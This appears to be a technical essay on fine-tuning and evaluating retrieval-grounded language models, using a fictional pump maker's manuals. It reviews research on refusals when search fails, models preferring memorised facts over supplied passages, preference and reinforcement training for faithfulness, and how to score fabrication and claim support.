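The pump maker can estimate $f$ by running a few hundred real questions through its search and checking whether the returned pages contain enough to answer them. If 27 of 300 searches fail, the estimate is 9%, plus or minus about three to four points. The questions have to be real because technicians also ask about things that nobody wrote down, whereas questions that a model generated from the manuals always have an answer somewhere in the archive.

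A language model can do the first round of checking, since judging whether passages are sufficient doesn't require knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels 93% of the time. When failures are rare, a large share of the flags can still be wrong. Among 1,000 questions with 90 failed searches, a rater with the same error rates would flag about 140, and about 60 of those would have sufficient passages. The estimated failure rate would be 14% instead of 9%. If all the flagged prompts received refusal targets, over 40% of those targets would teach the model to refuse when the passages contain the answer.

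Their labelled set was deliberately difficult, so ordinary manual pages should cause fewer errors. Still, an engineer should review every prompt flagged as insufficient before it becomes a refusal example. There will be few enough to make this practical.

#### The wording and the passages

Trust-Align's example refusal apologizes for not finding an answer in the search results. If every refusal opens with the same apology and every answer opens differently, the first token determines whether the model answers or refuses, before it has written anything about the passages. Training targets can delay this by opening the same way in both cases, for example with a note on which pump each relevant page describes. A refusal would then read: "The assembly page is for the Varda 310. These pages do not give the flange bolt torque for the Varda 210." This extends RAFT's quoted reasoning to refusals,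 and its effect on excessive refusal would need testing.

Instructions in the prompt are a poor substitute for training. Song and colleagues tested models on ASQA with two worked examples and no further training. Llama 3 8B answered 1.5% of the questions, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 98.5%.

The model can also learn accidental cues for refusing. It may treat the Varda 310 page as a reason to refuse if that page appears in every refusal example and no answered one, or treat the name "Varda 210" as a reason if questions about that product appear only with refusals. *GRACE* keeps the number of passages fixed and varies the difficulty of the insufficient sets so that the model can't use superficial patterns to tell them from the sufficient ones.

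The pump maker can remove both cues by using some questions twice. The first prompt contains the Varda 210 assembly page, the Varda 310 page and three others, and its target is 42 Nm. The second is identical except that another distractor replaces the Varda 210 assembly page, and its target is a refusal. CA-RAFT also shows each question with and without its evidence, but it keeps the same answer both times, which teaches the model that the evidence is optional.

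Whatever share the team chooses, fine-tuning builds one level of caution into the weights. Joren and colleagues also tried controlling refusals from outside the model. A small logistic regression predicts the risk of an error from a sufficiency label and the model's own confidence in its answer, and the system withholds the answer when that risk is too high. In the better cases, accuracy on the questions answered was 2 to 10 points higher than with confidence alone, though for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue the sufficiency label added nothing. The pump maker could set a strict threshold for questions about torques and a looser one for questions about noise, and change either without retraining.

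## Teaching the model not to ignore the passage

The pump maker's Varda 100 has been on sale for fifteen years. Its flange bolts took 38 Nm until the company changed the gasket and raised the torque to 42 Nm. Catalogues, parts shops and repair forums have all printed the old figure, so a pretrained model may well know it. A technician asks for the torque, the search returns the new edition of the manual, and the prompt contains the line "Flange bolts: 42 Nm". The model answers "38 Nm" from memory instead of using the figure in the prompt.

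### How memory can win

When the model is about to write the figure, the page and the model's weights both affect the scores of the possible tokens. Attention carries "42" over from the page, while the name "Varda 100" retrieves "38" from the weights. The model tends to write whichever figure scores higher, and no separate step checks which source is newer.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, traced this contest to a few attention heads in the later layers of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Some mainly promote the answer in the prompt, and others mainly promote the remembered one. The researchers gave the models false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and measured how often the models answered in line with them. In the pretrained models, disabling the five heads most important for promoting the prompt's answer lowered that rate by 83 percentage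 points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Disabling five random heads from the same layers changed it very little.

Estimates of how often models answer from memory instead of the passage vary widely. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called ConFiQA, which uses passages about well-known people and things with one or more facts replaced by false ones of the same type. On single-step questions, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 36% of the time and GPT-4o 12%. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 70% and 52% for the same two models on the same kind of question, and *REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% for Llama 3 8B. Only comparisons within one study mean much, because the studies use different prompts and scoring rules. *Context-DPO*, for instance, gives no credit to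 a response that also mentions the original fact.

### Reliance that rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that fine-tuning on instruction data makes a model use supplied texts more, but only for a while. An increase was expected, because instruction data often includes a text to work from. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on general instruction sets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data. Every 50 steps, they tested whether the model would follow a text that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining.

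They wrote or adapted three main tests:

- Biographies of 500 real people, in which a program had swapped details such as names and achievements.
- 400 questions about invented world events, such as an earthquake that makes Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat.
- Instructions to complete a famous saying with the wrong word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

Before training on TULU, Llama 2 7B followed the text for about 40% of the questions about world events. This rose to almost 90% early in training and then declined gradually. On the sayings, the score rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Meanwhile, the model's average on four standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving, so a team that tracked only such benchmarks would have missed the decline.

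The same rise and fall appeared across the model families and instruction sets. It also appeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and when the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the supplied text.

Goyal and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's declining reliance on the passage. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain it, because reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Forgetting would have lowered reliance from the start. To test whether the model had memorised facts during fine-tuning that contradicted the test passages, they removed the 5% of Alpaca that mentions countries or capitals and tested the model on false capitals, but reliance still fell. It also fell when they kept only the 30% or so of examples that came with a text, to test whether there had been too few of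 them. It fell even on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

They also measured how well the model could predict each target answer without the text, and removed the quarter of examples it predicted best. With this filter, reliance on the text barely dropped on Alpaca and did not drop at all on SQuAD. The smaller training set can't be the reason, since keeping only the examples with a text had removed far more of Alpaca without stopping the fall. However, training on the filtered Alpaca set gave lower scores on the standard benchmarks than training on the full set.

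The harmful examples are those in which the text repeats what the model already knows. Goyal and colleagues call the other examples "context-critical". The text can also become redundant partway through an answer. If the text names a country and the task is to list that country's five top goalscorers, the model can predict the last four names from the first.

### Why the gains reverse

Their theory uses a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input has a context token $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, for example Bangkok, Thailand and "capital". The scores for the answer are

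$$f = \sigma_c\, W_H^\top W_V\,\phi(c) + \sigma_s\, W_H^\top W_V\,\phi(s) + \sigma_r\, W_H^\top W_V\,\phi(r)$$

where $\phi$ is a token's embedding, each $\sigma$ is the attention that token receives, and $W_V$ and $W_H$ turn embeddings into scores for possible answers. In a context-critical example, only the context token favours the right answer. In a redundant one, pretraining has already tied Thailand to Bangkok, and the subject favours the right answer more strongly than the context does. Training then goes through these steps:

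1. The context-critical examples start with a high loss, so they supply most of the gradient. They move attention towards the context and away from the subject.
2. Once the model attends to the context, their loss is low. The redundant examples now have the larger gradient, and they move attention back towards the subject, which predicts their answers better.
3. The embeddings of all subjects share one direction, and those of all context tokens share another. A shift learned on some subjects therefore applies to all of them, which would explain why removing countries and capitals from Alpaca didn't help.
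4. In a test where the context and the subject favour different answers, the context's answer gains probability after the first step and loses some after the second.

The formal result holds for some learning rate and covers two steps, with $W_V$ frozen and at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. Further results show that adding examples without context, whose facts the model already knows, strengthens the pull towards the subject from the first step. If $W_V$ can change, the model also starts to memorise the context-critical facts, which gradually makes those examples redundant too.

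A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how two questions can push the model's attention in opposite directions. Suppose the training set has one question about the unpublished Varda 210 and one about a famous pump whose manual agrees with the web. Full attention on the page adds 8 to the score of the right figure in both cases. Full attention on the name adds 20 for the famous pump and nothing for the Varda 210. The scores of 100 wrong tokens stay at zero. If $a$ is the share of attention on the page, the rest is on the name, and $p$ is the current probability of the right figure, then the log-probability of the right figure changes with $a$ at the rate $8(1-p)$ for the Varda 210 and $-12(1-p)$ for the famous pump.

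| Attention on the page | Push from the Varda 210 | Push from the famous pump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5.17 | −0.001 | +5.17 |
| 75% | +1.59 | −0.02 | +1.57 |
| 100% | +0.26 | −0.39 | −0.13 |

With small training steps, attention would settle just below 100%, where the two pushes cancel. The toy version therefore explains why the rise stops but not why a long decline follows. Memorisation could explain the decline, because once the weights store the Varda 210's torque firmly enough, the question about it also starts to pull attention towards the name. In Llama 2, attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues don't treat this as proof of the mechanism, because deep networks mix information from the context and the question as it passes through the layers.

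### What this implies for expert facts

Facts the model doesn't know are the most harmful ones in closed-book training. Goyal and colleagues did not study expert data, but their results suggest that the same facts may be the most useful when the page is in the prompt, because the model can't predict the answer any other way. If so, the Varda 210 would be a better example for grounded training than a pump whose torque is widely available online.

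The training set also needs varied ordinary examples. Lee, Yoon and colleagues' models scored lower on reading tests after training only on passages about invented entities.

The pump maker could choose its general examples with the filter used by Goyal and colleagues, computing the loss on each grounded example without its passage and dropping those the model already predicts well. It should also train for few passes over the data, since the model no longer needs the passage for an unpublished torque value once it has memorised it. Closed-book questions keep general knowledge in use but probably make the model rely less on the passage, so an assistant that always has documents should be trained on few of them.

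However, even a perfect set of unpublished facts only trains the model to read the passage when it has no answer in memory, and for the Varda 100 the model remembers a conflicting figure.

### Marking the examples that need their context

Removing redundant examples discards data useful for other purposes. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) kept the redundant examples and marked the others. They found that instruction-tuned models often became worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text, largely because of the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B Chat found 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it, so the model had kept most of the ability but used it less with the template.

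With the template, the models gave less attention to the user's tokens and more to the assistant's. Manually scaling attention to the user's tokens back up raised the 13B model's score from 92.1% to 93.8%, but slightly lowered its results on a test that requires arithmetic on facts from a text.

Their remedy works during training. An already fine-tuned model reads each example, and the researchers calculate how much attention its answer gives to the user's messages:

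$$s_M(Y_m) = \frac{1}{|Y_m|}\sum_{y \in Y_m}\max_{h \in H}\sum_{x \in X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_m} \mathrm{Att}_h(y, x)$$

$Y_m$ is the answer in turn $m$, the $X$s are the user's messages up to that point, and $h$ runs over the attention heads of one middle layer. If the score exceeds a threshold, Wang, Bai and colleagues append a special indicator token to the user's message. The model can then learn to attend closely to the prompt when the token is present, and developers add the token whenever the context matters. Wang, Bai and colleagues report better results than ordinary fine-tuning on context-dependent tasks for three pretrained models, with similar general performance.

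The pump maker would add the token to every prompt that contains search results. But the score counts attention to everything the user supplies, including the question, so an answer from memory could still score high if the model attended closely to the words "Varda 100" in the question. The loss without the passage measures more directly whether an answer needs the page.

### Altered passages

A team can train the model to override its memory by changing a fact in a passage and making the same change in the target answer. For example, if a famous pump takes a torque of 38 Nm, the team can change the figure to 55 Nm in both the passage and the target. According to the theory, any attention to the pump's name then raises the loss, because the name predicts the wrong answer. Longpre and colleagues explored this kind of training, as did Li and colleagues with a method called KAFT.

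Goyal and colleagues added question-answering examples with swapped names to their instruction sets. When these examples made up 10% of Alpaca, the model followed the altered biographies, which resemble the added data, much more often. It did not improve on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, presumably because the added examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts. When they made up 1% of TULU, accuracy on SQuAD did not change, but the examples had little benefit.

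Training only the attention weights that control which parts of the input the model attends to helped with the invented world events, but not with the biographies or the sayings, and it can lower general benchmark scores. This result weakens the earlier guess that attention-only training would suit grounded data.

The alteration has to cover every occurrence of the original answer. If the page also gives the torque as 28 pound-feet, changing only the newton metres makes the page inconsistent. Goyal and colleagues avoided older test sets partly because automatic replacement had missed some occurrences.

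A judge model may also wrongly reject a target answer that is faithful to the altered page but false. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked people and GPT-4o to grade 50 answers based on passages. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.90 between people but only 0.79 between GPT-4o and people. In one case, an answer matched the passage, but GPT-4o marked it down because the passage gave dangerous advice about toothache.

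Real revisions are a better source of training examples than invented ones. The pump maker can search its archive for values that changed between editions, check which old values the base model still gives from memory, and pair those questions with the new pages. These pages contradict the model's memory, as altered passages would, but don't teach it anything false. If there are too few real revisions, the pump maker can add altered passages, as long as they stay out of the search index.

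### Preference training against the remembered answer

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of "42" and lowers "38" only indirectly. Preference training can target both. In Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues paired each altered passage and question ($x$) with a preferred answer $y_w$ that reasons from the passage and a rejected answer $y_l$ that reasons from the true facts. The loss for one pair is

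$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\sigma$ is here the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may drift apart. The quantity $r(y)$ measures how much more probable training has made the answer $y$. The loss falls as the passage's answer gains probability relative to the remembered one.

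The table gives the share of single-step ConFiQA questions that each model answered from the passage. The prompt in the second column combines an instruction with a question about the opinion stated in the passage.

| Model | Untrained | Special prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
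| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The preference pairs also came from ConFiQA, so these models had already been trained on the same format. They also improved on altered passages for Natural Questions, scoring between 89% and 98%, compared with 78% to 87% for the special prompt alone.

Bi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can't teach a model to use the passage well, but other evidence contradicts this. Si and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to raise Llama 3 8B from 58.2% to 70.3% on ConFiQA, and Lee, Yoon and colleagues' grounded models gained about 15 points on conflicting passages. Bi and colleagues' fine-tuned baseline barely differs from the untrained model, so it may have had too little training.

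In REFO, Wang, Tang and colleagues made the preference pairs without altering any passages. The model answers a question once with the passage and once without it, and the first answer becomes the preferred one. A separate scoring model keeps only pairs in which the passage supports the first answer clearly better than the second. In later rounds, the pairs compare the current model's answers with those of its previous version. Each round needs only 1,000 questions with passages.

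On a version of Natural Questions with swapped answers, REFO raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 73.5% to 90.1%, compared with 82.8% for Context-DPO. Accuracy with unaltered passages also rose, from 80.2% to 92.0%. On ConFiQA's hardest questions, however, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 43.2% with REFO and 47.0% with Context-DPO.

This method suits the pump maker because the answer the model gives without the page, "38 Nm", can serve as the rejected answer. Both answers are in the model's own wording, so the preference training can't simply reward an engineer's style. The page should stay in the prompt for both answers during training, because FLAME showed that training a model to imitate details it can't see can make it hallucinate more.

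### Rewarding answers that match the passage

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Their method, CANOE, starts with facts from Wikidata. GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question for each of 10,000 examples. Some passages state the answer directly and others require several steps of reasoning. A third group mixes passages on different facts, and a fourth contains false facts.

For each prompt, the model writes several responses, each with some reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. A response earns a point if its short answer matches the expected one. To score the long answer, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the passage and check whether the model can then find the right short answer. The response earns a third point for using the correct format. Training favours the responses that score above the others for the same prompt.

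The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The supervised version used the same 10,000 training questions as CANOE. FaithEval contains multiple-choice questions about passages that contradict common knowledge. The search column averages scores on four ordinary question-answering sets with real search results. The last column gives the share of summaries in which a checker found every statement supported.

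| Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | Search results | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped on ConFiQA but more than halved accuracy with real search results. The passages in the training examples always contained the answer, but real search results often don't. This difference can't fully explain the drop, since CANOE improved with the same training data. A team that trains on altered passages should also test the model on its ordinary search results.

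Altered passages accounted for only part of CANOE's gain. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, average accuracy on the short-answer tasks fell from 73.1% to 67.8%, still far above the untrained model's 51.9%. Without the reward for long answers, the model began to copy fragments of the passage instead of writing full answers, and a quality score for its long answers fell from 79.7 to 23.5. However, this reward can miss invented details. A response that gives the right torque but adds an invented maintenance interval would still lead the model to the right short answer and be rewarded.

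*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares these methods on newer models and adds its own, ProbeRAG. The paper found that a small classifier can detect from a model's internal activations whether a statement conflicts with the model's memory. ProbeRAG splits the passages into statements, tags the conflicting ones, and trains the model with an additional loss that rewards attention to the tagged text. The figures are exact-match scores on single-step ConFiQA questions.

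| Model | Untrained | Context-DPO | CANOE | ProbeRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.2 | 63.9 | 86.5 | 94.3 |

Context-DPO gained nearly 28 points on one model and nothing on the other, so a team can't assume a published gain will carry over to its own base model. A competing method's developers ran the comparison, and they had less reason to tune Context-DPO well.

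### When the passage is wrong

Nearly all of these conflict tests count repeating a false passage as success. The training examples reward the same behaviour. A model that would otherwise correctly answer 38 Nm for a pump's torque learns to answer 55 Nm when the passage gives that figure. If a misprint in the real manual turns 42 Nm into 420 Nm, a model that has learned this behaviour perfectly will give the technician the wrong figure.

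The published safety checks don't measure whether these models would use their own knowledge to contradict a false passage. Bi and colleagues report that Context-DPO barely changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Si and colleagues report that CANOE preserved factual accuracy. Both teams tested the models without passages, so the results show only that the models kept their knowledge.

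Pushing a model towards its passages can also introduce new errors. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that do this without fine-tuning, through prompts or changes to how the model picks its next token. Across two methods and two datasets with conflicting passages, errors from sticking to memory fell by an average of about 6.4 percentage points, but errors from taking the wrong information from the passage rose by about 6.7. (The paper's summary swaps these two figures.) Fine-tuning may do better, but a team should count both kinds of error.

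#### Terse claims and fluent ones

Instruction-tuned models already resist some false statements. Pandere and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on two kinds of false context. Terse context is a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." Fluent context adds invented evidence, such as a career in the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim.

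| Model | Terse, pretrained | Terse, instruction-tuned | Fluent, pretrained | Fluent, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false sentence, but they still accepted most of the fluent false passages. They seem to respond to presentation more than to truth. The fluent passages also repeat the false answer several times and end with an explicit question, so fluency may not be the only cause. The models are small, most of the facts concern athletes and their sports, and the prompts had no chat template. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't test the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues saw during training.

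This kind of scepticism is a problem for the pump maker, because a terse torque-table entry such as "Flange bolts: 42 Nm" looks more like the rejected sentence than the accepted passage. Besides the manual's title and date, a full sentence explaining the revision may help. But a note that the torque "rose from 38 Nm to 42 Nm" could backfire, because Kortukov and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that models stick to a remembered answer more often if it appears anywhere in the context. The training set should therefore include examples with such notes.

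#### The same passage can help or harm

Sun and colleagues argue that how much a model should rely on its context depends on the task. They first established what each model believed, then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. They instructed the model to use only the passage in some tasks and only its own knowledge in others.

GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, had trouble both relying only on a passage and ignoring one. When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower if the passage absurdly contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. When it had to use only its own knowledge, accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. Contradictions made little difference on tasks that only required copying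 a sentence from the passage.

The model let its own knowledge interfere when the instructions called for the passage, and vice versa. Training it to rely more on passages in all cases would help with the first problem and probably worsen the second.

### Obeying the passage or judging it

There is a good case for having the pump maker's assistant follow the supplied passage. The company maintains its manuals and answers for them, whereas what the model remembers can't be traced to a date or an author. The model also has no reliable way to check unpublished torques. If it compared 42 Nm with the figures it knows for similar pumps, it would mostly reject values for being unusual, and those are the values a technician most needs the manual for. An error in a page is also easier to fix than an error in the model's judgment, because someone can find the page and correct it for every later question.

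A model has more reason to judge the passages it is given when their sources are less controlled. A search that covers forums and customers' emails will return mistakes and perhaps text planted to mislead the model. A good technician would question a torque of 420 Nm even if it came from the manual, and a model that knows the usual range could at least warn the reader. Finetune-RAG aims for this kind of caution by training against invented documents, but its test can't show whether the model is judging the content or recognising GPT-4o's style.

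The two goals conflict less if the training set separates judging whether a page applies from judging whether its value is correct. The model should always judge whether a page applies by checking the pump's name, the edition and the date, since all of that evidence is in the prompt. It should not use its memory to overrule the value on a current page that applies. If the base model reliably remembers a different value, the target can report both: "The current manual gives 42 Nm. Older published sources give 38 Nm." The technician then learns about the revision. For an unpublished torque, the target should leave out the second sentence because it would have no basis.

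Models need training to report disagreements between passages. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two passages with conflicting answers and expected it to present both. It scored 59.7 out of 100 when both answers were plausible and 66.6 when one was absurd.

Whether the model follows a passage can also depend on the passage's source. The software that assembles the prompt could label each passage as a company manual or an outside page. Altered or revised passages would then appear in training only with the company manual label. When an outside page contradicts a well-known fact, the target answer would point out the disagreement and not adopt the claim. This resembles the indicator token of Wang, Bai and colleagues, but nobody has tested it for this purpose. The software must add the label outside the passage, because otherwise an outside page could contain a fake one.

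The model would still repeat a misprint in the company's own manual. A model that checked the manual against its prior knowledge might catch the 420 Nm, but it would also flag correct revisions such as the Varda 100's. A short program that compares every torque in an answer with the maximum for that bolt size would catch the misprint regardless of how much the model relies on the manual.

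## Testing the trained model

Fine-tuning can make a model better at reading manuals but also make it invent more answers when a search fails. A single average over all test questions would hide this, so the pump maker needs a separate test for each kind of failure. The questions should come from manuals left out of the training set, such as those for two newer pumps, the Varda 250 (47 Nm) and the Varda 260 (52 Nm).

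### Five versions of the same question

| Passages in the prompt | A good answer | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | "47 Nm", with the sentence that gives it | Misreading the page, or refusing although the answer is there |
| Gold passage with distractors | The same answer | Taking 52 Nm from the Varda 260 page |
| Distractors only | "These pages do not give the flange bolt torque for the Varda 250." | Borrowing or inventing a figure |
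| A passage that contradicts memory | The figure in the current manual | Ignoring the passage |
| None | "I do not have a torque for the Varda 250", but a normal answer to a general question | Guessing, or refusing what the model knows |

The fourth test needs a pump whose torque the model has memorized, such as an older Varda 90 that catalogues list at 30 Nm and the current manual lists at 34 Nm. The team should first ask the model for the torque several times without supplying passages. If it doesn't reliably output 30 Nm, it has no memorized value for the manual to contradict.

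Comparing the conditions helps locate a fault. A model that does well with the gold passage alone but badly with distractors can read a passage but picks the wrong one. If it fails with the gold passage alone, the passage itself may be damaged, for example by a torque table that lost its columns. The prompts with and without the gold passage should form matched pairs, as in training.

Testing the same questions with and without their evidence can show whether a model refuses because the evidence is missing or because of the type of question. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions that combine several facts and to refuse questions that need only one. The model would have looked excellent on a test with the same split, because it correctly answered 81.8% of the first kind when the evidence was present and refused 98.6%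 of the second kind when it was missing. But when each question was tested both ways, the model got both versions right for only 27.4% of the first kind and 31.5% of the second. It had learned to recognise the type of question. A copy trained on paired examples scored 61.0% and 75.3%.

They also ran the paired test on 39 models without further training. Of these, 35 answered without evidence clearly more often than they refused with it. Qwen3.5 9B with thinking on did best on the combined measure, getting both versions right 64.4% of the time. Thinking lowered its rate of answering without evidence from 32% to 17%, but raised the rate for the larger Qwen3.6 27B from 28% to 57%. This is another reason to test with the setting used in deployment.

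### Questions from before training

The five conditions show how the model behaves now, but some of its faults may have existed before fine-tuning. To identify the new ones, the team needs a set of closed-book questions that the model also answered before fine-tuning. Half should be general questions that it answered reliably then, and half should be questions whose answers it had no way to know, such as those about unpublished torques for pumps outside the training set.

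After training, the team asks the same questions and compares each response with the earlier one. A correct answer that has become wrong suggests forgetting, and a refusal that has become a specific figure is a new fabrication. Totals can conceal these changes. Suppose the model refused 70 of 100 unanswerable questions before training and 55 afterwards. The net drop of 15 could consist of 25 refusals that became figures and 10 guesses that became refusals.

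Testers should also put the same questions to a closed-book copy, trained on the same answers without the passages. If both copies produce more invented facts than the original model, training with the passages has not prevented the problem. If only the closed-book copy does, that is good evidence that grounding helps.

The instruction in the prompt has to stay the same in every comparison. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models on 125 questions about facts from Wikidata. A strict prompt allowed answers based only on the supplied facts, while a permissive one also allowed the models' own knowledge. When the prompt contained no facts, the models scored 0.299 out of 1 with the permissive prompt and 0.035 with the strict one, and nearly all of this apparent loss of knowledge came from following the strict instruction.

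This difference had produced a false result in Canedo's own work. The first version of the experiment used the strict prompt with facts and a looser one without them. Supplying the facts seemed to lower scores by 0.082 on questions that needed three steps. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the facts raised scores by 0.268.

The pump maker would therefore run the no-passage questions twice, once with the assistant's normal instruction and once with a permissive one. The first run shows how the assistant will behave when the search returns nothing, and the second shows what it can still answer without a passage. Each result can be compared only with the original model's result under the same instruction.

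### One test result and several scores

Suppose the pump maker tests 200 questions, of which 140 come with a gold passage:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage present | 120 | 5 | 15 | 140 |
| No gold passage | 0 | 25 | 35 | 60 |

Precision is 120 correct answers out of 150 attempted, or 80%. Recall, counting only false refusals as misses, is 120 out of 135, or 88.9%. Despite respectable precision and recall, the model fabricated answers to 25 of the 60 questions that lacked evidence, or 41.7%.

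Recall doesn't measure this because it excludes the 60 questions without evidence. Precision includes the 25 fabrications, but it combines them with the five errors the model made when it had the right page, and it depends on how often the search fails. If only 9% of searches failed and the model behaved as before, precision would be about 92%, but the model would still fabricate answers to 41.7% of the questions without evidence.

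Precision also rises when a model refuses more. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FLAME's training improved accuracy on attempted questions from SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short facts, but only because the model declined more often. The overall share of correct answers did not change. A useful report for the pump maker would therefore list the six counts in the table before any combined score.

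A script can check whether the figure in each of the 25 wrong answers appears in the prompt. If 18 came from another pump's page and seven appeared nowhere, the 18 are a reason to train with harder distractors, and the seven suggest guessing. Correct answers without evidence should be counted separately, because they may come from memory if the fact is published but are lucky guesses if the question asks for an unpublished torque.

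Sixty questions is also a small sample. The model fabricated on 25 of them, which gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 30% to 54%, so a second model that fabricated on 35% of the questions might be no better. With 200 questions, the uncertainty would shrink to about seven points either way.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A question about a torque value has one answer to check. When a technician asks how to reassemble a pump, the scorer has to split the response into claims and compare each with the passages, much as a reviewer checks a training target.

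*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version of this method. The paper describes a family of models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic research. Its scorer compares each claim with the sources cited in the same paragraph. It gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, then averages the points. Models often cite a source only the first time they use it, so a second step accepts an unsupported claim if it follows from claims that have already passed.

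Suppose the Varda 250 page says to tighten the flange bolts crosswise to 47 Nm and check them after the first run. The model answers with four claims:

| Claim | Support | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The torque is 47 Nm | Full | 1 |
| The bolts need tightening crosswise | Full | 1 |
| The bolts need checking after 50 hours | Partial: the page gives no number of hours | 0.5 |
| The threads need oil first | None | 0 |

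The average is 62.5%. If the model copied six more correct sentences from the page, the average would rise to 85%, but the answer would still contain the invented advice about oil. That advice matters because oil changes how much tension a given torque puts on a bolt.

A stricter method rejects the whole answer if any claim lacks support. Padding an answer doesn't improve its result, but long answers are much more likely to fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported and errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-claim answers will pass. A team that reports the average should also report how many answers contain at least one unsupported claim, and perhaps count invented torque values separately.

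Neither method measures whether the answer is complete. In Chen, Parker and colleagues' journalism test, GPT-5.4 had the highest support score of the 12 models (0.93) and the lowest completeness score (0.37).

### When factuality and faithfulness disagree

Support scores measure whether an answer is faithful to the supplied documents, although both *Thomson* and Google's FACTS tests call this "factuality". An answer that repeats a misprint from a document therefore gets full marks. But an accuracy score won't penalize an answer that gives a correct torque value from memory and cites a page that doesn't contain it.

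Models that do well at answering from a supplied document can do poorly at answering factual questions without one, or vice versa. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on both abilities in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. FACTS Grounding tests the first by asking for long answers, and FACTS Parametric tests the second.

| Model | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
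| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory, but somewhat lower when given documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro with documents but scored less than half as high from memory. A company that supplies the documents has little reason to choose a model by its score from memory.

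For its own test, the pump maker can store two reference answers with every question, one for what the passage supports and one for what is true. These will usually agree. Where they differ, as with a deliberately altered page, the scorer should report a result against each answer.

### Errors in the scoring

A change in the format of a model's responses can change its score even if its ability hasn't changed. Canedo's strict prompt required responses to begin with "Answer:", and the scoring program searched for that line. The permissive prompt didn't require it, so when that search failed, a second routine tried to extract the answer from free text. The second routine found answers in 76 responses, all to the permissive prompt.

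When the right facts were supplied, the strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045 points with the second routine switched on and to raise it by 0.039 with the routine switched off. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same responses. Canedo concluded that the experiment could not measure the effect, and more responses would not have helped.

Citations caused a similar scoring error. When the facts appeared in a graph database's notation, some models cited them in that notation, and the scorer gave those citations no credit. Correcting this raised the faithfulness score for that format from 0.686 to 0.839.

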